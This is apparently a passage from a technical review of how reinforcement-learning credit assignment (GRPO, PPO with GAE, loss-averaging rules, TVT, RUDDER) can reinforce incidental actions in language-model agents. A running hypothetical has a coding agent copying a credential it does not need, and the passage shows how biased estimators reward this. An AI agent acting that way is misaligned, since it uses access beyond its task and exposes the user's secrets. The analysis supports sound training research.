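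Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) proved a general version of this for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability, in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. If the sampler favours likely tokens more than the policy does, a constant positive advantage lowers entropy on average and a constant negative one raises it. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the responses in a group, but their sum over tokens can be nonzero because responses differ in length. Long responses fail more often, so the net advantage in their runs was negative when cut-off responses counted as failures and positive when those responses were left out of the update.

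A model with two billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems under both rules. With truncated sampling, entropy rose under the first rule and fell under the second. With exact sampling, the difference almost vanished. In longer runs with truncated sampling, where cut-off responses counted as failures, entropy grew so much that accuracy on held-out problems fell from 46 per cent to zero within 50 updates.

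The probability ratios that help correct for an older policy do not work here. They cannot restore tokens that the sampler never draws, and for the other tokens they only scale the push by the share of probability kept. In the experiments, this correction left 98 per cent of the difference between the two rules. Computing the policy's probabilities over only the tokens the sampler kept removed nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues found that seven of 55 frameworks, reports and recipes that disclose their training sampler train with an uncorrected mismatch. They measured entropy in written solutions. The mathematics implies that agents' incidental commands drift in the same way, but this still needs to be tested.

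Clipping can also give the drift a direction. PPO and GRPO often make several updates from the same batch, and clipping stops them from pushing a token's probability further up once it has risen by more than a set fraction, commonly 20 per cent, or further down once it has fallen by that much. A token that starts at probability 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12, but one that starts at 0.9 can never reach it, because a 20 per cent rise would take its probability above 1. The upper limit therefore cuts off lucky gains for rare actions but not their unlucky losses, and the lower limit does the reverse.

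*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates these effects by analysing random rewards, which favour no action, and finds both effects named in its title. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), an eight-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems lost entropy steadily with both clipping limits at 20 per cent. Raising the upper limit to 28 per cent reversed the decline and improved test accuracy. The rewards there were real, so some of the lost entropy may reflect ordinary learning. Wang and colleagues found that four clipped updates per batch made the drift from truncated sampling seven times larger.

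Without clipping, whether entropy rises or falls depends on the starting policy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) simulated GRPO on two actions with rewards that didn't depend on the action, and entropy grew only when the policy started strongly skewed. Likewise, entropy in the single-logit random walk rises on average if the more likely action has a probability above about 0.82, and falls otherwise.

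### Penalties and bonuses that oppose drift

Many training recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no choice with logit z and starting logit z₀, its average push is

$$-\beta\,p(1-p)\,(z-z_0)$$

The penalty's pull grows with the logit's distance from its starting value, so the spread between runs eventually stops growing. With β = 0.04, α = 0.5, eight episodes per update and a starting probability of 0.5, the typical distance levels off at about 1.1, which corresponds to a copying probability of 0.25 or 0.75. With 32 episodes per update, it levels off at about 0.46, which corresponds to a probability of 0.39 or 0.61. The factor p(1 − p) weakens the pull when p is near 0 or 1, so the penalty is slow to undo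 a habit that is already strong. The penalty also preserves the starting model's habits, including copying credentials if that model often did so.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability across its actions. For a yes-or-no choice, its effect follows the same formula with z₀ = 0, so it pulls the probability towards one half. This makes copying less common in a policy that copies in 99 per cent of episodes, but more common in one that copies in only 1 per cent.

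The KL penalty and the entropy bonus do not distinguish useful actions from useless ones, and both also limit how much training reinforces the useful ones. Developers do not always include them, and Wang and colleagues, for example, trained with neither.

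## How averaging over tokens changes the credit

After computing each episode's advantage, training code averages the per-token terms into a single loss, which each update is meant to reduce. The averaging rule sets each token's weight, which under some rules depends on the episode's length. Under those rules, an action that changes the length can gain or lose probability even if it doesn't affect success.

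### The main rules

Suppose a group has G episodes and the agent wrote T_i tokens in episode i. Leaving out clipping, the update follows

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})$$

and the rules differ in the weight w_i. The original GRPO takes the mean within each episode and then the mean over episodes. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, takes one mean over all the tokens in the group, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives code that does the same over a whole batch. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant C, such as the maximum length.

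*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng et al., 2025) introduced GSPO, which corrects for old episodes with one ratio per episode. This ratio, s_i, is the geometric mean of the tokens' ratios of new to old probability. The GSPO gradient, as written out in *HISPO* (2026), keeps GRPO's division by length. GSPO also clips whole episodes, so every token in a clipped episode loses its gradient, including those of an early setup action. *Workflow-R1* (2026) applies a similar method to sub-sequences of multi-turn episodes.

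Agent training sometimes divides the sum of an episode's token terms by its number of turns, K_i, instead of its number of tokens. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard multi-step GRPO that does this.

The table gives the total weight on an early 20-token command in a group of two episodes. One episode has 1,000 tokens and 10 turns, and the other has 100,000 tokens and 100 turns. C is 100,000 and s_i is 1.

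| Rule | Weight per token | Command in the short episode | Command in the long episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode mean (GRPO) | 1/(G·T_i) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| GSPO | s_i/(G·T_i) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Division by turns | 1/(G·K_i) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mean over the group's tokens (DAPO) | 1/(T_1 + … + T_G) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | 1/(G·C) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Only the comparison within a row matters, because changing the learning rate can cancel any factor common to all episodes. Under GRPO and GSPO, the same command counts 100 times as much in the short episode as in the long one. Under DAPO's formula, it counts equally in both, although it would count more in a group of only short episodes.

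### Credit for making an episode longer

Incidental actions contribute nothing to the average update as long as the log-probability gradient averages to zero over the possible actions. If the weight on that gradient depends on which action the agent takes, the weighted average is no longer zero.

Take an incidental action that makes the agent write more. Let a be the expected advantage at that point in the episode, which is the same with or without the action, and assume for now that length doesn't depend on whether the episode succeeds. Under the per-episode mean, leaving out the common factor 1/G, the average push on the action's logit is

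$$p(1-p)\,a\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{yes}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{no}}}\right)$$

Suppose the agent has just installed the package, so its chance of success is 0.8. The baseline is 0.5, so a is +0.3. With probability 0.5, the agent then does something useless that lengthens the episode from 100 tokens to 200. The average push toward this useless action is 0.25 × 0.3 × (1/200 − 1/100) = −0.000375. If the agent had not installed the package, a would be −0.3 and the push would be +0.000375. Per-episode averaging therefore discourages padding when a is positive and encourages it when a is negative.

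These numbers look small because dividing by length shrinks every push. An action that kept the episode at 150 tokens would have to lower the chance of success by 22.5 percentage points to get the same −0.000375. The distortion can also reverse the credit for an action that affects the chance of success. In this example, once the package is in place, training favours an action that doubles the length only if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 points. In the failing run, training favours such an action unless it lowers the chance by more than 20 points.

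For small changes in length, the distortion is roughly the credit an action would get for changing the chance of success by −a times the fractional increase in length. It is therefore negligible for a 20-token copy command in a 100,000-token episode. But a search through unrelated directories that adds 10 per cent to the tokens the agent writes is treated as if it had also lowered the chance of success by three percentage points when a is +0.3, or raised it by three points when a is −0.3. Dividing by turns makes even short commands matter, because one extra tool call in a 20-turn episode adds 5 per cent to the divisor however few tokens it contains.

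At the first choice in an episode, the expected reward equals the baseline on average, so a and the average push are both zero. The average push is no longer zero if failures and successes differ in length. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, successes take 100 tokens, failures take 200, and a useless first action adds 100 tokens to each. The shorter successes lose more weight per token than the failures do, and the average push on the action is about −0.0002.

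Dividing by a constant removes all of these effects. Taking a mean over tokens removes most of them, because one episode makes up only part of the divisor. In a group of eight where the other episodes average 150 tokens, the push in the first example is about a ninth as large as it is under the per-episode mean. With hundreds of episodes in the divisor, the push is negligible.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) identifies a different problem with the mean over tokens. If failed answers are longer than successful ones, they contribute more tokens, so the negative part of the update outweighs the positive part. This does no harm to an incidental action on average, because a long failure contains more choices and the push at each choice still cancels. The imbalance matters when the sampler doesn't match the policy, as with truncated sampling.

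### Experiments on written answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the effect on length by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO on competition problems from the MATH dataset. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They evaluated the trained models on five mathematics benchmarks. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers substantially shorter on the benchmarks. The paper plots these lengths but does not give the numbers. A three-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining showed a similar contrast.

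The direction of the result fits the derivation, but Dr. GRPO also omits the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the length term. The length term also can't explain all the growth in answer length seen in reasoning models. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared answers to 500 MATH questions from DeepSeek-V3-Base and from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from it by reinforcement learning. Incorrect answers grew from an average of 1,039 characters to 8,206, and correct ones from 621 to 4,965. Both grew about eightfold, although the bias alone would favour shorter correct answers.

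*DAPO* reports that per-episode averaging let answer length and entropy rise unhealthily, because the loss barely penalised gibberish and repetition in very long answers. Averaging over tokens instead raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition only from 41 to 42 per cent. The developers kept the change mainly because it made training more stable.

Huang and colleagues then compared the two averages, holding everything else fixed. They trained two models on each of two sets of mathematics problems. The mean over tokens gave higher peak accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but the per-episode mean gave higher final accuracy in three of the four. The differences ranged from 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points. Their own rule takes the mean over tokens separately for successful and failed episodes, then weights each mean by the number of episodes in that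 group. It had the best final accuracy in three of the four comparisons.

The direction of the length bias also varies between tasks. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that high accuracy leads to shorter answers and low accuracy to longer ones, and that the bias affects GSPO more than GRPO. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trained a vision model to list the objects in an image. Shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages early in training, and per-episode averaging pushed the model towards listing too few objects. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* notes that Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant, reduces bias but increases gradient variance.

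### A test with web agents

Bai and colleagues provide the most direct test on agents. They trained two versions of an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model to complete tasks on real websites, with limits of 10, 20 or 30 steps depending on difficulty. One version divided each episode's contribution by its number of steps, while the other always divided by 10. At the start of training, failed episodes averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1, mostly because failing agents ran out of steps. Dividing by the number of steps therefore gave a token in a typical failure about 2.4 times less weight than one in a typical success.

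Success on held-out websites was almost the same under both rules, but the agents trained with division by steps took more steps and wrote about a third more at each one. An episode that has already run for ten steps is probably failing, so its expected advantage is negative. The derivation predicts a push towards more steps in that case.

Much of the extra text was note-taking. The agent saw only the previous screenshot and its own previous response, and it carried information forward in a memory field that it rewrote at each step. Under division by steps, the memory gained roughly one new entry per step, 34 per cent of entry names were generic placeholders such as "current_step", and 7 per cent of episodes ended with the same set of entry names they had started with. With the constant divisor, 11 per cent of entry names were generic, and 65 per cent of episodes ended with the same set.

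Three further comparisons support the explanation. With a different algorithm that also divided by steps, memory grew too, but less. Telling the agent to compress its memory reduced the extra editing but did not remove it. Doubling the step limits, which lets failures run longer, made the memory grow more. Each setting had only one training run, so part of the difference could be chance. Still, the agents stored more information, with no gain in success, because of how the loss weighted long episodes.

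### Tool outputs and shortened contexts

Training code excludes tool output from the loss with a mask, which is 1 for each token the policy sampled and 0 for every other token. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mask for a terminal agent that can take more than 300 turns. In an episode of tens of turns, roughly 10,000 tokens count towards the loss.

If the code computes T_i from the mask, printing a huge file adds only the command's few tokens to the divisor, though reading the file may lead the agent to write more later. If the code wrongly counted tool output in T_i, it would shrink the credit for every action in an episode with long outputs.

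Some systems also mask whole episodes, leaving them out of the loss. When *DAPO* masked answers cut off at the length limit, its AIME score rose from 30 to 36 per cent. But masking also makes an episode's weight depend on its length. Suppose half of all attempts succeed with or without a useless action, and the action makes half of the failures hit the limit. If the baseline still counts the cut-off failures but the loss leaves them out, the action is penalised for only half of its failures. At p = 0.5, its average push is then +0.03 before any division by length, a fifth of the push on installing the package.

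When an episode's history outgrows the model's context, the software cuts old text or replaces it with a summary. A trajectory-wide estimator can still credit actions whose text has been removed. AsyncWebRL, according to its *Algorithm Design* documentation, turns each step into a separate training example and gives every example the whole episode's advantage. The first step therefore gets the same advantage as the last, even though the agent can no longer see the first step by the time it reaches the third.

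Cutting the context changes what an early action can achieve. An installed package still works after the install command has left the context. But in the variant where seeing the copy command prompts the agent to install the package, the average push towards copying falls to zero if the software removes the copy command before the agent decides whether to install. A summary preserves the effect only if it keeps the information that prompts the installation. If the policy writes the summary, the summary's tokens are also actions, and training credits them with the final reward.

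Mistakes in rebuilding the history can remove credit altogether. If the code trains only on the final, shortened context, tokens cut earlier receive no gradient. Yang and colleagues note that chat templates, which format a conversation for the model, can delete earlier reasoning when the software renders the history again. Training then conditions later tokens on a different history from the one the policy saw when it chose them. Their system keeps the exact tokens from generation. This change and a fix for the model's internal routing together reduced the gap in log-probabilities between training and generation from 0.021 to 0.013.

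Splitting an episode into examples can also change the averaging rule by accident. If the code averages within each example and then over examples, an episode split into 50 examples gets 50 times the weight of an unsplit one.

### Rules in current open training

In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that five popular open implementations of PPO, including the widely used training library verl, divided the loss by response length, although PPO's published objective doesn't. In 2026, Huang and colleagues described the mean over tokens as verl's default.

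Open agent systems now use several rules. Wei and colleagues averaged over tokens for their terminal agents, and they list this as one reason an update may depart from the true policy gradient. AsyncWebRL's code divides each advantage by 10 and then takes the mean over all response tokens in the batch, so in practice the constant divisor only rescales a mean over tokens. *ACLArena* (2026) trained agents with GSPO at every stage, citing its stability over long episodes. The Qwen team, which developed GSPO, says it contributed to the latest Qwen3 models.

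## How a critic passes credit back to early steps

With a trajectory-wide estimator, installing the package and copying the credential receive different credit only on average over many episodes. PPO can credit them differently within one episode because its critic makes a new prediction of the final reward after each step. An early action's credit then comes partly from the actual outcome and partly from the critic's later predictions, and a parameter called lambda sets the proportions.

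### The one-step error

Let V̂(h) be the critic's prediction after the history h, as opposed to the true average V(h). The critic's error at step t is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\hat V(h_{t+1})-\hat V(h_t)$$

where r_t is the reward at that step. With an outcome reward, r_t is zero until the end, so the error is simply the change in predicted success. At the last step T nothing remains to predict, and the error is R − V̂(h_T).

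In the running example, a perfect critic's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the agent installs the package. The errors are +0.3 for the installation, 0 for the copy, and either +0.2 for success or −0.8 for failure at the end. They add up to +0.5 or −0.5, the same R − b that REINFORCE would give every step.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine these errors into one estimate for each step, known as GAE:

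$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots+\lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_T$$

Lambda lies between 0 and 1. The full formula also has a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards and would bias credit even with a perfect critic. Language-model training usually sets this factor to 1, so it has no effect. A step is normally one token, but Zhang describes a method, AgentPRM, that applies GAE to whole turns.

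### Lambda at 1 and at 0

When λ = 1, each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, so only R − V̂(h_t) remains. The critic is then just a baseline, and every action is still credited with the whole outcome. Because V̂(h_t) doesn't depend on the action at step t, subtracting it doesn't change the average update. Schulman and colleagues point out that the estimate is therefore unbiased however inaccurate the critic is.

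PPO at this setting differs from GRPO mainly in its baseline. GRPO's group mean estimates the expected reward at the prompt, and *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond et al., 2025) notes that this estimate becomes worse for later tokens. This adds noise to the policy gradient but no bias. A critic can track how the expected reward changes during the episode, but a poor critic adds more noise than the group mean does. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) proves that a critic lowers the variance only if the variance of its errors is smaller than the variance of the true values it predicts. The true value is 0.8 if the agent installs the package and 0.2 if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A critic whose typical error exceeds 0.3 is therefore a worse baseline there than the constant 0.5.

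When λ = 0, an action gets only its own one-step error. With a perfect critic, copying the credential would get zero credit in every episode, so its probability wouldn't drift. But the outcome enters only the last step's error, so an early action gets credit only if the critic's prediction changes as soon as the agent takes it. If the prediction doesn't rise until the agent runs its tests 100 steps after the installation, the test command gets the +0.3 and the installation gets nothing.

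Lambda cannot direct credit to particular early steps without a critic. Parthasarathi and colleagues added lambda to GRPO by using the episode's group-relative advantage in place of every one-step error. Apart from clipping, a token's weight then depends only on its position, so two neighbouring commands early in a long episode still get almost identical credit. Their method beat GRPO by more than three points on average across five mathematics benchmarks, but the gain can't have come from distinguishing useful tokens from useless ones within an answer.

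### How much of the outcome reaches the first step

GAE is also a weighted average of forecasts. The prediction made k steps later has weight (1 − λ)λ^(k−1), and the actual outcome has the remaining weight, λ^(T−t). PPO commonly uses λ = 0.95. At the first step of a 200-step episode, the outcome's weight is 0.95^199, or about 0.00004, and more than half of the total weight is on predictions made over the next 14 steps. The episode's success or failure therefore has almost no direct effect on the credit for its first action. A 0.3 rise in predicted success 100 steps after the installation adds only 0.006 × 0.3, or about 0.002, to the installation's credit.

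Training the critic can still pass credit for the outcome back to early steps. If earlier episodes with the package mostly succeeded, the critic can learn to predict success as soon as the package is in place. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) point out that a small λ weakens this effect too if the critic's training targets use it, because the critic's early predictions are then trained to match its later predictions instead of the outcome. They therefore trained the critic with λ = 1 and kept λ = 0.95 for the policy.

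Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, went further and made the policy's λ depend on the length l of the response:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\kappa\,l}$$

The weights on the one-step errors add up to roughly 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 at λ = 0.95 however long the episode is. The new rule makes the sum κl, a fixed fraction κ of the episode length l. Wei and colleagues show that the outcome's weight at the first step then approaches e^(−1/κ) in long episodes instead of falling to zero.

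| Setting | λ for 200 steps | Outcome's weight at step 1 of 200 | Outcome's weight at step 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00004 | effectively 0 |
| κ = 0.05 (VAPO) | 0.90 | 0.000000001 | 0.000000002 |
| κ = 0.5 (Wei and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| κ = 1.5 (Wei and colleagues) | 0.997 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With VAPO's own κ of 0.05, λ is below 0.95 for any response shorter than 400 tokens. In a response of 10,000 tokens it is 0.998, so the estimate for an early token draws on predictions hundreds of tokens ahead, but hardly at all on the outcome. Even so, removing the length-adaptive λ from the full recipe lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 60 to 45. The two larger values in the table come from the terminal-agent runs of Wei and colleagues, where the outcome counts directly towards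 the first command.

### When accompanying success earns credit

Suppose the agent first decides whether to diagnose the bug, which it does in half of its runs, and then decides whether to copy the credential. It copies the credential in 90 per cent of runs with a diagnosis and 10 per cent of runs without one. It succeeds in 80 per cent of runs with a diagnosis and 20 per cent of runs without one. Copying still has no effect on success.

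Suppose a critic's only inputs are the step number and whether the agent has the credential. Before the choice, no run has the credential, so the critic predicts the overall average of 0.5. Afterwards, nine in ten runs with the credential also include a diagnosis, so the critic predicts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for those runs and 0.26 for the others. Both predictions are correct averages, and no critic limited to these inputs could do better. But with λ = 0, the update credits copying with 0.74 − 0.5 = +0.24 and declining with −0.24, as if copying had caused the difference. Researchers use the term "policy confounding" for a correlation that comes from the policy's own behavior.

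The table gives each action's effect under each estimator, which is the average advantage of taking the action minus that of declining it after the same history. The third row assumes that many steps remain after the copy.

| Estimator | Effect of diagnosing | Effect of copying |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.60 | 0 |
| Possession-only critic, λ = 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Possession-only critic, λ = 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
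| Possession-only critic, λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Critic that uses the diagnosis, λ = 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

At λ = 0, the useful action, diagnosing, gets no credit, and most of the credit it should get goes to copying, which is useless. The average gradient on the logit for copying is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.043, both with and without a diagnosis. An action that really raised the chance of success by 48 percentage points would get the same gradient.

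The same critic does no harm at λ = 1, where it is only a baseline. The contributions from copies and refusals therefore cancel on average after each history, as they did in the directory-listing example.

For λ between 0 and 1, the false effect is 0.48 × (1 − λ^n), where n is the number of steps until the outcome or a better prediction corrects the critic. If test results correct the prediction ten steps after the copy, λ = 0.95 gives a false effect of 0.19. If nothing corrects it before the end of a long episode, the two settings used by Wei and colleagues would give false effects of about 0.4 and 0.2.

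Retraining the critic as the policy changes does not quickly solve the problem. Suppose training raises the logit for copying equally in runs with and without a diagnosis. By the time the agent copies in half of the runs without a diagnosis, it copies in 99 per cent of those with one. An up-to-date critic then predicts 0.60 with the credential and 0.21 without, so copying still gains credit.

As Schulman and colleagues state, a λ below 1 adds bias when the critic is inaccurate. Yuan and colleagues argue that GAE can use any value function without biasing the policy gradient, which contradicts the example above. Their derivation correctly removes the baseline V̂(h_t) but leaves in the critic's later predictions, which can depend on the action.

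Yuan and colleagues' own experiments contain such a bias. They started the critic from a reward model, which gave low scores to unfinished answers. Early tokens received inflated advantages, and the policy's answers became much shorter. The inflation doesn't cancel as a baseline does, because it is larger for ending the answer than for continuing it. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 either way and the critic predicts 0.3 for any unfinished answer. With λ = 0, stopping has an average advantage of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, and continuing has an average advantage of 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Training with a critic like this would also discourage an agent from long preparation.

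### What the critic needs to see

If the critic's prediction takes the diagnosis into account, it moves to 0.8 or 0.2 before the agent reaches the credential, and copying the credential no longer changes it. A language-model critic usually receives the same text as the policy, including the diagnosis, but learning to use that information is harder. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), one of several recent attempts to train better critics for long agent tasks, notes that sparse rewards make it difficult to learn reliable comparisons between individual steps.

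Showing the critic the machine's current state instead of the text would recreate the problem. The critic could see the file left by a copied credential, but it would miss a diagnosis that changed nothing on the disk. The agent's next actions depend on what it has learned, so two histories can lead to the same state but have different chances of success. A critic that sees only the state can only predict their average. In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2021) prove that such a critic's estimate of a history's value is in general biased, and that giving the critic both the state and the history removes the bias.

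The critic may not need the full history. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) shows that the state and the policy's own memory are enough, because the policy chooses its actions through that memory. In a simulated chase between two quadrotors, this critic learned faster than one given the full history. It did only slightly better than the state-only critic, in an arena with walls, where the history held information that the state did not.

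Wei and colleagues gave their terminal critics the hidden grading tests and the machine's target state, neither of which the policy could see. This extra information does not bias the baseline if it is independent of the current action given the history, as is true of tests written before the episode. But this condition only keeps the baseline from adding bias, and when λ is below 1, the critic's predictions for later steps must also be accurate.

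Comparing value estimates learned with different λ can reveal that a critic's inputs are missing relevant information from the past. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) proves that these estimates agree when nothing relevant is missing, and almost always disagree in a broad class of problems where something is. In the credential example, bootstrapping from the possession-only critic gives the diagnosis a value of 0.5, while using actual outcomes gives 0.8. But both methods give copying a value of 0.74, because both average over runs with and without a diagnosis. The comparison therefore reveals that information is missing, but not that the credit for copying is wrong. Allen and colleagues also used the disagreement as an extra training loss to push agents to remember more, and these agents often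 did significantly better than ordinary ones with memory.

### Noise against bias

Trajectory-wide credit is correct on average but noisy. Bootstrapped credit is less noisy, but the critic's errors bias it. In the credential example, with a constant baseline of 0.5, the push on copying averages zero, which is correct, and has a standard deviation of 0.15 per episode. With the possession-only critic and λ = 0, the standard deviation falls to 0.058, but the average becomes 0.043. A larger batch reduces the noise but not the bias, so the bootstrapped estimate has the smaller typical error for batches of up to 10 episodes, and the trajectory-wide estimate does for larger batches.

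Wei and colleagues describe the same trade for the whole gradient. They measure how closely an update points in the direction of the true policy gradient by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. For a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here c is the cosine between the estimator's long-run average and the true gradient, and ν measures the estimator's noise. A larger batch brings the result closer to c but never above it. The experiments used a simulated running robot, with about two million episodes to estimate the true gradient at each checkpoint. Every version of PPO had a lower c than GRPO, but PPO had lower noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. The version that relied most on its critic lost more of its alignment with the true gradient as training went on.

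## Hindsight and counterfactual methods tested in small environments

Several research groups have tried to avoid both the noise of trajectory-wide credit and the bias of a critic by working backwards from a reward to the early actions that led to it. They tested their methods mainly in small simulated environments, where the experimenter decides which early action matters and can check whether the agent learns to take it. In a common test, the agent can pick up a key at the start of an episode but needs it only much later, to open a door.

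### Temporal value transport and the key-to-door task

In *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a first-person version of this task called Key-to-Door. In the layout described in the paper's 2018 preprint, the agent first spends 5 seconds in two small rooms that contain a key, and picking up the key earns nothing. It then spends 30 seconds in a larger room, where it can collect apples worth 5 points each. Finally, it reaches a locked door and, if it has the key, earns 10 points by opening it. The agent acts 15 times a second, so about 450 steps separate the key from the door.

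Random variation in the apple rewards makes the key's value hard to estimate. Each of 120 squares holds an apple with probability 0.3, so an agent that collects every apple earns 180 points on average, with a standard deviation of 25. A baseline computed while the agent is still near the key cannot predict this variation. If the agent took the key in half of its episodes and always opened the door when it could, it would still need about 100 episodes to bring the standard error of the key's estimated effect down to 5 points, half the true effect.

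Hung and colleagues derive an approximate signal-to-noise ratio for the gradient g from the key phase:

$$\text{SNR}\approx\frac{\lVert\mathbb{E}[g]\rVert^2}{C\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{apple reward})+\mathrm{Var}(g\text{ without apples})}$$

C does not depend on the rewards, and the formula does not include the length of the delay. The delay matters only through the varying rewards that arrive during it. The experimental results are consistent with this. In a related task, the agent had to look for a coloured square at the start and recognise it after the apple phase. Agents with ordinary credit assignment learned to look for the square when the apples were worth nothing, despite the 30-second delay, but failed when each apple was worth 5 points. In Key-to-Door, a fixed number of apples disrupted learning much less than a varying number with the same average.

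Temporal value transport (TVT) skips over the apple phase. The agent stores a record of every step in a memory. When it predicts its future reward at a later step t′, it searches the memory and gives each past step t a weight w. If the search finds a strong match, TVT adds part of the prediction to the rewards at the remembered steps:

$$r_t\leftarrow r_t+\alpha\,w_{t'}(t)\,\hat V_{t'+1}$$

Here α is 0.9. To predict its reward when it reaches the door, the agent needs to recall whether it took the key. TVT therefore sends the prediction back to the steps where the agent took the key, and ordinary training treats the prediction as an immediate reward there.

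The agent with TVT learned to take the key. Three comparison agents did not learn this reliably: one with the same memory but no TVT, one with a simpler memory, and one with no external memory. Each learning curve is an average of five training runs. The agent with no external memory did learn to take the key when the apple rewards varied little, so the task doesn't strictly require a special method.

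TVT also helped agents gather information. In one task, the agent could touch three objects at the start to find out which would later earn 20 points and which would lose 10. With TVT it usually touched all three, while with the same memory but no TVT it touched about one.

But an agent may recall a step because it helps predict the reward, even if the step did not cause the reward. Suppose a coding agent recalls copying the credential whenever it has done so, and predicts a 0.8 chance of success. With a weight of 1, copying receives a bonus of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even though it did not contribute to success. The bonus would cancel only if the agent recalled that step equally strongly when it chose not to copy. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that transporting value needlessly can distort behaviour. On a control task where memory was useful but long-term credit was unnecessary, TVT did slightly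 worse than the same agent without it.

### RUDDER

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, instead train a separate model to predict an episode's final return from the steps so far. The model is an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from one step to the next. If ĝ_t is its prediction after step t, that step receives the new reward

$$\hat r_t=\hat g_t-\hat g_{t-1}$$

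The first step receives the first prediction, and a correction at the end makes the new rewards add up to the actual return. In the running example, an accurate model's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the agent installs the package, so the installation receives +0.3. Copying the credential doesn't change the prediction, so it receives no reward.

This is the same one-step error that a critic makes, and it raises the same choice that λ controls. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same however poor the predictions are, because every episode keeps its total reward. That protects an algorithm that credits each action with all the rewards that follow. Learning is much faster if each action gets only its own new reward, but then the model's errors bias the credit, as a critic's errors do at λ = 0.

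The model must also change its prediction promptly. A passing test late in an episode predicts success by itself, so a model could learn to rely on the test and ignore the installation that made it pass. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they train the LSTM to predict the return at every step and feed it the differences between consecutive steps, so that later inputs don't simply repeat earlier ones.

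In Trace-Back, one of the tests of RUDDER, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid. Moving up and then right at the start loses 50 points immediately but gains 150 at the end. Any other opening earns 50 points immediately and nothing later. In 100 trials, RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes to reach 90 per cent of the best possible return than standard methods that learn action values and several methods that add hints to the reward. Its advantage also grew with the delay in two other tasks, including one where the agent had to defuse a bomb before it exploded at the end of the episode. These comparisons mostly used lookup tables of action values, which are far simpler than a language model's policy.

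The gains were smaller on 52 Atari video games, where Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO. PPO with RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and had higher final scores on 29, while plain PPO did better on the rest. The improvement was clearest in games with long delays before the reward, such as Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards.

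Later methods divide the return more directly. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that gives every step an equal share and another that uses least squares to fit a reward for each step, so that the rewards add up to the return. With enough episodes, a least-squares fit would assign 0.6 to installing the package and 0 to copying the credential, even in the example where a directory listing makes both more likely. The fit separates the two actions because some episodes contain only one of them.

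### Hindsight credit assignment

A critic estimates how likely an outcome is after an action. Hindsight credit assignment (HCA), which Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, estimates how likely the action was, given the outcome. Let h(a | s, y) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached y. By Bayes' rule,

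$$\frac{h(a\mid s,y)}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(y\mid s,a)}{P(y\mid s)}$$

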